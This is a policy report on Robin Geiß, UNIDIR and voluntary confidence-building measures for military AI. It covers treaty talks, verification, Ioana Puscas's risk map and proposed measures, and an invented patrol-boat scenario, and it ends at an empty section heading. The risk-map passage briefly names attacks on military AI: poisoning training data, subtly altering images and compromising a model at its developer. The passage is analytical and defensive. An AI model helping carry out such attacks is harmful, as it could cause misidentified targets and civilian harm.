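# Robin Geiß on confidence-building measures for military AI

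## Robin Geiß, UNIDIR and the idea of confidence-building

Robin Geiß, whose name UN documents spell Geiss, is a German international lawyer who has directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva since April 2021. He wants governments to reduce the dangers of military artificial intelligence now, through practical and mostly voluntary steps, because a global convention is unlikely soon. He made that case in a Beijing lecture in 2026. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported his call for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare. Diplomats call the kind of steps he wants confidence-building measures, or CBMs. The most familiar example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

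Geiß, who argues for voluntary measures, has spent most of his working life on binding rules. He came to disarmament from international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a war may fight and protects people who take no part in it. He holds a doctorate from Kiel and a master's degree from New York University. According to the United Nations announcement of his appointment, he was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2004–05 and again from 2007 to 2010. He then held a chair in public international and European law at Potsdam until 2013 and directed a research project at the Freie Universität Berlin. Before joining UNIDIR, he ran the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security and held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy. He is also an editor of the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, according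 to *Robin Geiss*, UNIDIR's biography of its director.

### What UNIDIR can and cannot do

In December 1979, the UN General Assembly asked for a disarmament research institute, and UNIDIR opened in Geneva the following year as part of the UN's training and research institute. According to a UN account of its origins, the Assembly decided in 1982 to make UNIDIR autonomous. Its statute took effect in 1985. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting a board of trustees, which oversees the institute's work and finances. Under the statute, the director hires the staff and carries out the work programme, and neither the director nor the staff may seek or take instructions from any government.

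Funding is UNIDIR's weaker point. In the UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), member states repeated their concern that the institute relies almost exclusively on voluntary contributions, and they urged donors to attach few or no conditions to how it spends them. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* puts income for 2025 at 12 million US dollars from 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The AI research had fewer funders. In 2024 they were Microsoft, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Norway and five European Union members, but not the United States, China or Russia.

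With that money the institute does research, brings people together and advises. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), which Geiß submitted to the General Assembly, lists 132 publications and 175 events in 2025. The largest event was its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, with more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online. Staff also held regional consultations ahead of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of meetings outside the UN, and supported the diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons. In June 2026 UNIDIR (2026) presented a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a permanent platform for this work. Much of the value lies in unpublicised meetings. In geneve-int.ch's *The Interview*, Geiß described the institute as "a discreet venue for dialogue"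 among policymakers on sensitive subjects.

UNIDIR has no vote on arms treaties. Its statute lets the director negotiate with governments over services the institute offers or receives, but not over arms. Only states can negotiate a treaty and accept its obligations, and they can ignore UNIDIR's recommendations.

Ioana Puscas, a researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, wrote the institute's main research on confidence-building for AI, three reports in all, while Geiß was director. Her framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), set out a two-stage project to map the risks and then look for measures against them. *AI and International Security* completed the risk map in October 2023. The second stage ended in 2024 with *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, in which Puscas offered states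 a list of possible measures and collected their reactions. The reports present Puscas's own views, and she notes that her list does not necessarily reflect a UNIDIR position, so it would be a mistake to read it as Geiß's programme, even where the two agree.

### Confidence-building before AI

The UN's disarmament office defines CBMs as "planned procedures" for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, reducing military tension and building trust between countries. The CBMs relevant to AI are voluntary and not legally binding. A state can adopt them alone, with one rival or with many. Transparency measures include sharing information, giving notice of activities and admitting visitors. Cooperation measures include contact points, consultations and help building another state's capacity. In constraint measures, states agree to limit a capability or refrain from some behaviour.

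These measures are all meant to keep states from misreading each other. Puscas points out that they do not remove the cause of a conflict. They also need not restrict the technology a country develops. Each of the Cold War examples addressed a particular way in which one side might misread the other.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no quick, dependable way to reach each other. Either could have acted on a guess about the other's intentions or on an outdated message. The hotline agreement of 1963 gave them a direct link, which Puscas describes as a telegraph circuit and a second circuit by radiotelegraph, not a telephone line. The two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. This shows that leaders found the link worth using in a crisis, but not that it prevented a war.

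American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed one another at close range at sea, and a captain could mistake a reckless manoeuvre or an accidental collision for the start of an attack. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two countries accepted restrictions on military activities in international waters and provisions on giving notice of naval exercises. Because this was a formal agreement between governments, it does not quite fit the modern definition of a CBM as voluntary and non-binding.

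The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement among 35 states from both sides of the Cold War divide. An army massing for an exercise can look much like one massing for an invasion, and a neighbour that fears a surprise attack may mobilise in reply. The states therefore agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observers, all voluntarily.

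Advance notice of a military exercise helps only if the recipient believes it. A government could use the announcement as cover, or its rival could suspect it of doing so. The Stockholm Document of 1986 addressed that suspicion by allowing inspections to verify the notice, so states no longer had to rely on the word of the country holding the exercise. The Vienna Document of 1990 went further by combining on-site inspections with annual exchanges of military information.

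The record since then is mixed. Puscas lists selective implementation, deception and policy changes after a shift in domestic politics among the common failures. CBMs are hard to enforce and verify because they are voluntary. But their voluntary nature has also at times drawn in states that would have stayed away from anything binding, and the same trade-off recurs throughout the debate on military AI.

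States have meanwhile applied confidence-building to fields where there are no troop movements to observe. In 2013 a UN expert group recommended voluntary measures for outer space, some dealing with capabilities and others with behaviour. The same year the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted its first set of measures for cybersecurity. These included sharing lists of national terminology, because governments that use a word differently can misread each other even without ill will. States now also have a global directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, which is loosely comparable to the hotline. UNIDIR helped run the directory's first simulation exercise, which involved more than 130 contact points from some 80 states.

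### Military AI is wider than autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Military AI is a much broader category, made up mostly of systems that do not fire weapons, such as software that sorts intelligence, supports decisions, plans missions, manages supplies, assists commanders or works in cyber operations.

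They can still do great harm. Puscas describes an image classifier on a combat drone that mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and sends the error to a remote command. If an officer there orders the strike, a human has made the decision, so the weapon is not autonomous in the sense just given. In another of her cases, a drone's navigation fails and it strays into a neighbouring state's airspace at a tense moment. There has been no attack, but the neighbouring state has little time to decide what the intrusion means.

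The distinction matters for diplomacy because the treaty talks concern only autonomous weapons. Puscas argued in 2022 that no outcome of the talks could cover the full range of risks from military AI, and she considered a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic. Her first point follows from the definitions, since even a strict treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would do little about the officer's faulty screen or the straying drone.

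### The treaty talks up to November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Since 2017 they have done so through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The principles are not themselves legally binding.

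CBMs were on the group's timetable in both 2023 and 2024, and Puscas found support for them among governments that otherwise disagreed. The role each government saw for CBMs depended on its view of a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement and others insisted that CBMs must not replace a legally binding instrument, and Pakistan argued that they make sense only alongside binding rules. Türkiye wanted to prioritise them as part of a step-by-step approach. The United Kingdom held that a binding instrument could not reduce risk by itself, and that states would need CBMs to implement one anyway.

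UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. In October of that year, there still seemed to be some hope of agreeing one. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described two plans. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, while the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the General Assembly. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument halfway through the Convention's Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

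The Convention, which had 128 members at the time, decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the compromise as giving countries two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the text.

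Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The group has a task and a date, but Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty. Because the new mandate leaves the legal form open, even the treaty track may end in voluntary measures.

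## Geiß's case for practical steps while treaty talks continue

Geiß has made his case mostly in talks and interviews. The main source is a lecture he gave at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 30 June 2026, which Yang covered for the *South China Morning Post*. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), an interview he gave two weeks earlier, explains more of what he wants in place of a convention.

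### From faster battle to practical steps

"Machine warfare is coming," Geiß told his Beijing audience. He meant both autonomous weapons and the pace of battle, which AI is speeding up. Speed matters because people in a crisis need time to notice misunderstandings. In the interview he said he worried less about any single application than about the combined effect of AI in military systems, cyber operations, critical infrastructure and the information environment. Each adds some uncertainty, and together they make a government more likely to misjudge what its rival is doing.

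In Tokyo in May 2025, Geiß described a scenario in which drones and satellites send battlefield data to data centres, where AI systems analyse it and decide what to attack, with no human taking part in the decision. According to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *Emerging Technology in International Peace and Security* (2025), he called this scenario plausible and asked who would be accountable for the result.

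Nuclear weapons make the risks of military AI more serious. In Beijing, Geiß complained that the superpowers talk too little about these weapons while AI is "destabilising the entire system". At the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, he had warned that AI in weapons and military decisions could undermine strategic stability, roughly a situation in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025) quotes him as saying that the world is in the middle of a "real-time experiment" with AI. He explains how AI could make a crisis worse, but does not point to a crisis in which it has done so. He also sees potential benefits in military AI. According to UNIDIR (2026), he said at the REAIM summit in February 2026 that well-governed systems could reduce harm to civilians by improving situational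 awareness and drawing attention to uncertainty.

He also argues that governance lags behind the technology, a point he repeated when UNIDIR (2026) announced its June conference on AI and security. In the interview he said that people working on arms control, human rights, development and digital policy were all dealing with AI, but in separate forums that connect poorly. He does not blame a lack of effort. He wanted better coordination, more capacity and better-informed dialogue, and said that "the goal is not a single, unified framework."

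In that sentence, Geiß was answering a question about the fragmentation of AI governance in general, not rejecting a treaty on weapons. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which co-hosted the lecture, summarised him as hoping that countries would jointly build a global governance framework (CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if by "framework" he means a loose set of rules and forums.

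In the Beijing lecture, Geiß conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present geopolitical climate. A year earlier, in Tokyo, he had sounded more hopeful about a narrower treaty on autonomous weapons, calling its 2026 deadline ambitious but justified given how fast the technology was moving. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by March 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, was saying that states would realistically miss that deadline.

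Geiß's case for practical steps depends on governments already agreeing on enough to act on. He says countries broadly share three principles: international humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, humans must keep control over the use of force, and AI must stay out of nuclear command and control.

States accepted in 2019 that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, but that did not settle what the law requires. The day after the lecture, Geiß helped to open a seminar where Chinese and UNIDIR experts were still discussing whether the law gives enough guidance and what meaningful human control is, according to CISS (2026). The draft text in Geneva uses the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which two armies could both accept while leaving very different decisions to their machines.

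The nuclear principle is the weakest. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, a civil-society bulletin on the UN's disarmament debates, supported a 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command but noted that the resolution's wording would not necessarily rule out integrating AI into nuclear command systems. A government could promise that a human will always make the launch decision and still let AI filter the warnings that person relies on.

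The argument still holds if governments share only the headings, because they then have a reason to discuss what the headings mean, and comparing definitions is an old confidence-building technique. But in acting on the shared core, they would spend much of their early effort finding out where their agreement stops.

Geiß says less about the steps themselves. He asks for sustained dialogue and practical cooperation among governments, industry, researchers and civil society. His trip to Beijing gives some idea of what he means. According to UNIDIR (2026), he met a vice minister of the Communist Party's International Department, UNIDIR staff met disarmament officials at the foreign ministry and visited two AI companies, and the institute signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua. These contacts between an institute and its hosts may help governments talk to each other, but they do not replace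 direct talks between governments.

In his July 2026 report to the General Assembly, Geiß also raises the possibility of unilateral initiatives, which a government can take without waiting for others. UNIDIR plans to explore them by studying how Cold War agreements began. He also credits the institute's online portals on AI and cyber policy, where users can look up national policies, with increasing transparency and trust, citing more than 60,000 views in 2025. Those views indicate interest in the portals, but they don't measure whether governments trust each other more than before.

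### He hardly uses the term "confidence-building"

The phrase "confidence-building measures" does not appear in the interview, the Paris remarks or either account of the Tsinghua lecture. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua official chairing the event, spoke of "mutual trust-building" in her closing remarks.

On 26 October 2023, Geiß gave the UN's disarmament committee a ten-minute report on the institute's donors, staff and publications (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 24th meeting*, 2023). He named responsible military AI as a priority for 2024 and listed "building trust and transparency" among the effects the institute wanted to have, but he did not call for confidence-building on AI. Another speaker on the panel did use the term, for measures in outer space.

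The phrase "confidence-building" comes up more often in discussions around Geiß than in his own statements. UNIDIR staff discussed good practice in confidence-building for military AI with the Tsinghua centre at the REAIM summit. The Beijing seminar in July had a session on whether such measures were feasible, but Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese officer, moderated it.

So the label belongs to diplomats and to Puscas, whose research gave it detailed content. Geiß's proposals overlap most with cooperation measures such as consultations and training. He has not publicly endorsed her list, and there is no good reason to assume he would defend every item on it.

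### A moratorium on technical thresholds

To prevent an unintended crisis, Geiß also went well beyond dialogue in Beijing and suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He presented this as a wish and said the United States and China should take it up. Yang's report doesn't mention specific thresholds, a duration or a body to oversee the pause.

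A threshold could be a task that states agree not to hand over to a machine, such as finding and attacking targets with no human in the chain, as in Geiß's Tokyo scenario, or nuclear command. It could also be a measured capability, such as how long a system can run a military operation without human input, or how reliably it can break into a defended network. Giving the job to scientists suggests a measurable threshold.

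Both versions have problems. Some states may already have crossed the most obvious line. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* says that autonomous weapons are causing casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A moratorium on those weapons would mean withdrawing them from a battlefield, which is much harder than promising not to build them. Measurement is also difficult. At UNIDIR's 2025 conference, one speaker said that nobody had yet settled what it means for an AI system to be robust, according to UN News (2025). Even if scientists could measure perfectly how often a system mistakes a bus for a military vehicle, governments would still have to make a political decision about what error rate to accept.

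A treaty would also need a way to detect violations. A large underground nuclear test shakes the ground, and monitoring stations in other countries can pick it up. Sully, an executive who used to work for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told the conference that AI-guided weapons leave no comparable forensic signature. He called the policing of international rules "the bit nobody wants to address". A drone that waits for its operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the need for approval. To check, an outsider would need access to code, logs or tests that armed forces normally keep secret.

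UNIDIR has worked on a related problem for nuclear arms through what it calls demonstrative verification, meaning procedures that produce credible information about compliance without elaborate treaty provisions. This approach would be difficult to apply to AI because inspectors cannot search every computer that might store a copy of a program, whereas they can look inside a bunker and see that it contains no warhead. Students at Tsinghua asked Geiß about verification, but the university's account does not include his answer.

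If Washington and Beijing adopted the moratorium voluntarily, it would count as a constraint measure, but it would require much more of them than most CBMs do. A hotline takes no weapon away from either side and is useful even between governments that deeply distrust each other. Under a moratorium, each side gives up a possible advantage in the belief that the other is doing the same, and falls behind if the other secretly cheats. A moratorium would therefore need either considerable existing confidence or the kind of verification found in arms control treaties. Participants in the Tokyo seminar blamed the slow progress towards an autonomous weapons treaty largely on a lack of trust that states would follow the rules. The same distrust would make a moratorium a poor first step, though perhaps a reasonable later one.

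A practical advantage of the proposal is that two governments could agree on it without winning over the other members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Zhou Bo, who also spoke at the lecture, thought China and the United States should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe. Experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, already hold a Track II dialogue on AI and security, where scientists could try out definitions before any official had to defend them. But a pledge by two countries would not bind Russia or the many smaller states that now buy and build drones, and Geiß counts proliferation among the dangers.

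### Would voluntary steps crowd out a treaty?

Geiß wanted binding rules long before he ran UNIDIR. In *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Geiss, 2015), he argued that humans must keep final control over decisions about life and death, and urged Germany to seek a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons under international law. His doubts in 2026 do not contradict this position, because they concerned a convention on military AI as a whole, a much larger undertaking.

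Germany, which Geiß advised on policy, tried to combine a ban with gradual diplomacy. According to the University of Glasgow's *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Germany reasoned that a ban would work only if the countries developing autonomous weapons joined it. The university wrote that account to demonstrate the influence of Geiß's research, so its praise for him calls for some caution. Still, it shows that he was advising a government that took a step-by-step approach years before his Beijing lecture.

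Many governments fear that confidence-building measures (CBMs) will replace a treaty. In 2022 a group of ten states proposed a roadmap to a new protocol on autonomous weapons and specified that CBMs should not be a substitute for it. The Non-Aligned Movement and Pakistan took the same position. Russia and Türkiye see the measures as valuable in their own right. A Russian working paper from the same year discussed them as part of regional and global security, without tying them to a treaty.

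The fear is understandable, because a government that dislikes binding rules can join a voluntary scheme without giving up much, present it as proof of responsibility and then say that a treaty is unnecessary. Diplomats also have limited time, and work on a notification scheme takes them away from work on a protocol. Russia's position gives the suspicion some basis, since the Glasgow account lists it with the United States and China among the countries that have invested in autonomous weapons and opposed regulation.

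The United Kingdom's reply that states would need CBMs even with a treaty has some merit, because armed forces would still have to explain to each other how they maintain the human control that a treaty required. Participants in the Tokyo seminar added that non-binding rules can become binding in effect if they attract strong political support. The 2026 REAIM summit declaration also fits the British view, at least on paper, because it acknowledges the Geneva talks and the UN resolutions on military AI (REAIM, 2026). At the summit, Geiß similarly asked for coherence between REAIM and the growing UN processes.

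Puscas found that each government's view of CBMs followed its view of a treaty. This suggests that having voluntary rules available was not changing governments' minds about binding ones, though voluntary work could still gradually take over the agenda.

Voluntary steps can also be hard to agree on. In den Bosch said in March that consensus was difficult even on non-binding elements. The United States, China and Russia are not on the list of endorsing states in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), so making a text non-binding does not by itself bring in the countries Geiß most wants to reach.

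Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the German political foundation that published his 2015 study, also published a more direct challenge to his argument, *Code and conflict*. The report argues that a broad group of countries could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons now, and that the rules would reduce risks and protect civilians even if some states stayed out. It says a treaty looks unrealistic only to those who insist that every country must join.

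Whether that defeats Geiß's case depends on the danger. A treaty among willing states could set a standard for their own armed forces and put some pressure on others. But it would do little about a misread signal between American and Chinese forces if neither country had joined, and he worries most about accidents of that sort. The fear that voluntary measures will displace a treaty also applies mainly to autonomous weapons, the only subject of the Geneva talks. A voluntary measure on decision-support software would not replace any treaty now under discussion. For autonomous weapons the risk is real, because a government that opposes binding rules can offer voluntary measures as the final outcome of the talks.

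## How the measures in UNIDIR's list would work

Puscas's research supplies the detail that Geiß's proposals lack, beginning with her risk map. In *AI and International Security*, she divided the risks into those of the technology itself and those to global security. She asked how each could start an armed conflict, make one worse or damage relations between states.

### The 2023 risk map

Puscas uses the term "safety risks" for AI failures that no attack caused. A common cause is brittleness, meaning that a system copes badly with unfamiliar conditions, so it may do well in tests and then fail in the field. A system can also learn a false connection. In *AI Risks Taxonomy* (2023), a shorter version of the map, Puscas describes an uncrewed ground vehicle that encounters trees near a warehouse and learns to associate the two.

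Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks. An attacker can corrupt the data a system is trained on, or subtly alter an image so that the system mistakes one object for another. An attacker can also make a drone misidentify its targets without seizing it, by breaking into the model at the company that developed it. Such attacks often take less expertise than building the model.

People also misjudge machines that work as designed. In the early 2000s, American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces, although the system had not technically failed. Operators had trusted it too much, and its displays were poor. Puscas counts this as a human–machine interaction risk, along with the opposite problem, where operators distrust a good system and ignore it.

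The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. A government may miscalculate if its analysts rely on a language model's faulty summary of a rival's behaviour. Escalation can be accidental, as when someone misuses a weapon, or inadvertent, as when a state deliberately does something it considers harmless but crosses a line for the other side. Proliferation includes the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, and the spread of military AI itself, since software costs almost nothing to copy.

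Puscas notes that accidental wars have been rare because leaders in tense moments have usually looked for a way out. She worries that an automated response may leave them no time to find one.

### Three types of measure

Puscas groups existing confidence-building measures by what states do under them, and each type has precedents in other fields. Transparency measures include the declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention make about their laboratories, vaccine plants and outbreaks of disease. As a cooperation measure, states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed in 2016 to nominate contact points for cybersecurity. A constraint measure in the 1999 Vienna Document limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a country may hold in three years.

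Constraint measures are less common in worldwide agreements than in those between two rivals or within a region. Puscas does not sort the ten suggestions in her 2024 list for AI by type, and several fit more than one.

### Sharing information

The easiest suggestion is for governments without a national AI strategy to commit to writing one, and for others to share their experience of doing so. A strategy gives other countries some idea of a government's intentions, which may prevent miscalculation. But most strategies consist of broad principles such as safety and responsible use. They do not set up a way to communicate with an adversary or set out what the armed forces would do after an accident. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), an American think tank, adds that such principles are unconvincing if a government's conduct plainly contradicts them.

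A more specific measure is sharing testing practice. Armed forces would voluntarily publish what they have learned about testing and evaluating AI. A defence ministry could explain, for example, how it tests a navigation system against satellite jamming, or when an update requires a new round of trials. Other countries could copy the good methods, which would reduce safety risks. Competitive pressure may also lead a government to cut its own tests short if it thinks a rival is rushing systems into service. Evidence that the rival tests carefully gives it less reason to do so.

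That evidence is limited, because a ministry can describe a demanding procedure and then skip it when a war begins. A brittle system may also pass every test its developers thought of. CNAS argues that public statements about testing carry more weight when a government also spends heavily on the institutions that do the testing. Outsiders can see some of that spending.

A legal review checks whether a new weapon complies with international law. Governments could publish the steps in their reviews and name the departments and experts involved, while keeping sensitive details secret. They could also pay to train reviewers in countries with less experience. Reviewers have to examine how a weapon behaves and what its operator can control, so better reviews could catch safety problems and problems of human–machine interaction before anyone deploys the weapon.

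A published procedure does not show whether a particular weapon passed, or on what evidence. AI also makes it harder to say when a review is finished, since an update can change how a weapon selects targets after the lawyers have approved it. The measure applies to AI-enabled weapons, so reviewers may never see the software that mistakes buses for military vehicles if a ministry classes it as an office tool.

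### Talking and working together

Of the measures listed, military-to-military dialogue deals most directly with escalation. Officers from different countries would meet at agreed intervals, perhaps once a year, to compare doctrines and rules of engagement. They would work through situations where an autonomous system could cause a crisis, then pass what they learned to their own forces. Puscas includes uses of AI other than weapons, so the officers could also discuss software that advises commanders.

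According to CNAS, a side that plans to send an autonomous vehicle into a contested area could first use such a channel to explain how the vehicle should behave, and the other side could ask questions. Officers can go into more detail in private than in a public statement, and they are under less pressure to look tough, but they may also mislead each other.

The dialogue is hardest to hold when relations are bad. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), China seemed to regard military contacts as a reward for less hostile American behaviour and had often rebuffed attempts to restore them. If one government cancels the annual meeting after every dispute, the meeting will be of little use in the next dispute.

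Two of the other suggestions rely on technical experts. Government specialists could agree on terms and standards for AI safety, either in working-level meetings or in a new international forum. Governments could also fund civilian research on safety and cybersecurity and support Track II exchanges, where academics compare methods for reporting incidents or testing systems by attacking them. Track II participants cannot commit a government, which makes the exchanges low-risk but also limits what they can achieve. Definitions are a sensitive subject even for specialists. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) attributes the deadlock over defining autonomous weapons to a fear that any definition could restrict a country's forces. However, space diplomats developed confidence-building measures without ever agreeing on what a space weapon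 is.

To limit proliferation, governments could tighten their domestic controls to take account of AI, and experts could brief other disarmament bodies, such as the one on biological weapons. But someone who wants to misuse AI can evade national controls by moving to a country with looser rules. Puscas also suggests a new group of governmental experts on confidence-building for AI, perhaps under the General Assembly. The group would not reduce risk by itself, but it would give states a regular place to work on the other measures. It could also duplicate existing talks and strain small delegations.

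Puscas mentions an AI safety reporting mechanism or database as a possible starting point that could later grow into wider cooperation, though incident reporting is not one of the ten headings. If one navy reported that sea spray had confused its image recognition, others could check their own systems for the same fault. They could also exploit it, so governments would be tempted to report only old or harmless failures.

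### Agreeing on limits

States could agree not to use AI for particular tasks, or to use it only within strict boundaries, and record this in a joint declaration. The measure is aimed at uses where one error could be catastrophic, such as nuclear early warning. In 1983 a Soviet system, which did not use AI in the modern sense, falsely signaled an American missile attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a future officer might trust a more capable system too much to question it, and suggests agreements on keeping people involved in early warning.

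The wording of a limit determines how much it prevents, as in the debate on nuclear command, and the most important limits can be the hardest to check. CNAS recommends that the United States and China keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines, but it also says that outsiders cannot readily verify whether a nuclear weapon is present. An exclusion zone for armed uncrewed vessels is easier to monitor because other navies can often see where a vessel is and sometimes what it carries, although they may miss small craft.

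A code of conduct for autonomous weapons could set red lines for deployment, specify how systems should behave near foreign forces and describe how to keep an incident from escalating. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972. According to Puscas, it would contain rules of acceptable behaviour, information about deployments and a channel for armed forces to consult each other.

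CNAS worries that a code of general principles might weaken momentum for anything stronger, while disputes over the details of a more precise code could end the talks or push countries into rival forums, as has happened with cyber codes. States can also violate a clear code, as the Soviet Union did when its warships pushed American ships aside in the 1980s, more than a decade after the 1972 agreement. CNAS still credits that agreement with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions.

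### An invented example: a patrol boat out of control

Two imaginary countries, Norland and Sudland, claim the same stretch of sea. One night, an autonomous patrol boat from Norland picks up false position signals, loses its link to shore and turns towards a Sudland frigate ten minutes away.

Without measures in place, the frigate's captain cannot tell whether the boat carries explosives, whether someone is steering it or whether Norland wants a confrontation. Nobody is aboard to answer the radio. The captain fires warning shots, but the boat's software does not react to them, and the captain then sinks the boat. Norland's commanders know only that they lost contact with the boat and that Sudland destroyed it. They put their aircraft on alert, and Sudland does the same. An accident started the crisis, but inadvertent escalation has made it worse. The captain considers sinking an uncrewed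 boat modest self-defence, whereas Norland sees it as an attack on its navy.

Now suppose that the two navies had discussed runaway vessels at their annual talks, agreed on a signal for loss of control, as CNAS recommends, and set up contact points staffed at all times. Norland had also given notice of uncrewed patrols in the area that week. When the link fails, the boat switches on the agreed lights and broadcasts the signal. Norland's duty officer calls Sudland's, gives the boat's last known course, says that it carries no explosives and accepts that the frigate may disable it. The captain turns away to gain time. The frigate may still have to sink the boat, but Norland expects that and has less reason to retaliate.

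Sudland still cannot verify that the boat malfunctioned. A government planning an attack could show the same lights and make the same call, or stage a breakdown to see how the frigate reacts. Norland could hand over the boat's logs later, but that would be too late to help the captain, and Norland could have edited them.

The captain can, however, watch what the boat does. CNAS considers it reasonably easy to verify an uncrewed vessel's movements, lights and broadcasts, but harder to verify whether it is remotely controlled or acting autonomously. If the boat holds a straight course while Norland's other ships stay away, it looks like a malfunction, but it is more worrying if the boat follows the frigate through every turn. The captain therefore has an innocent explanation in time to consider it and can check it against the boat's behavior, though this can't prove whether the explanation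 is true.

None of these measures helps if the danger is deliberate. CNAS doubts that confidence-building measures would have stopped a Russian military aircraft from interfering with an American drone over the Black Sea and colliding with it in March 2023.

### Where similar measures have failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has relied on self-reporting, but Puscas reports that states have submitted few declarations and done so inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem. Some governments may declare no major change while their biotechnology industry advances rapidly. Others make honest mistakes because they are short of time or their agencies do not coordinate. Outsiders can mistake these errors for concealment, so declarations may create suspicion.

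Critics have also warned that scientific advances could make the convention's forms outdated. This would probably happen sooner with forms about AI. A questionnaire about particular kinds of model might be out of date before diplomats finished negotiating it. Questions about what a system does and who supervises it should last longer.

On space security, governments struggled to balance openness against national security. Talks on putting measures into practice dragged on and stalled, and companies with satellites to protect began to define their own best practices. Private firms build much of the AI that armed forces use, so they could also define best practices, but they could not promise how an army would use their products.

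Voluntary measures can still have some force. Puscas found that states react sternly when a government abruptly abandons a long-standing practice, even one it had no legal duty to follow. India and China's agreements to reduce tension on their border did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but according to CNAS they may have kept the death toll down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms.

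### Secrecy and verification

The main technical objection is that compliance would be hard to verify, which is also a problem for Geiß's moratorium. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads emitted. Researchers can examine the inner workings of a neural network, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods for doing so do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

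Disclosure could also help an enemy. If a navy admits that its image recognition fails in fog, an opponent will attack in fog. According to The Conversation, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the result a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want to restrain military AI, but each fears that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit its restraint.

One reply is that the measures need not cover the software itself. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a country whose neighbour sends an AI-guided drone to the border may care more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works. The neighbour can explain the deployment without revealing any code. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, but they see confidence-building as a useful tool.

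These replies are convincing for drones, ships and vehicles, which other countries can watch, but weaker for decision-support software, which does not cross a border or carry lights. For such software, states would have to rely on dialogue, shared testing methods and each other's assurances. China may also object to verification itself. CNAS says Beijing tends to see verification as favoring the stronger side and regards trust as a condition for it, while Western governments hope the measures will build trust.

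### Miotto's plan for adapting the Vienna Document

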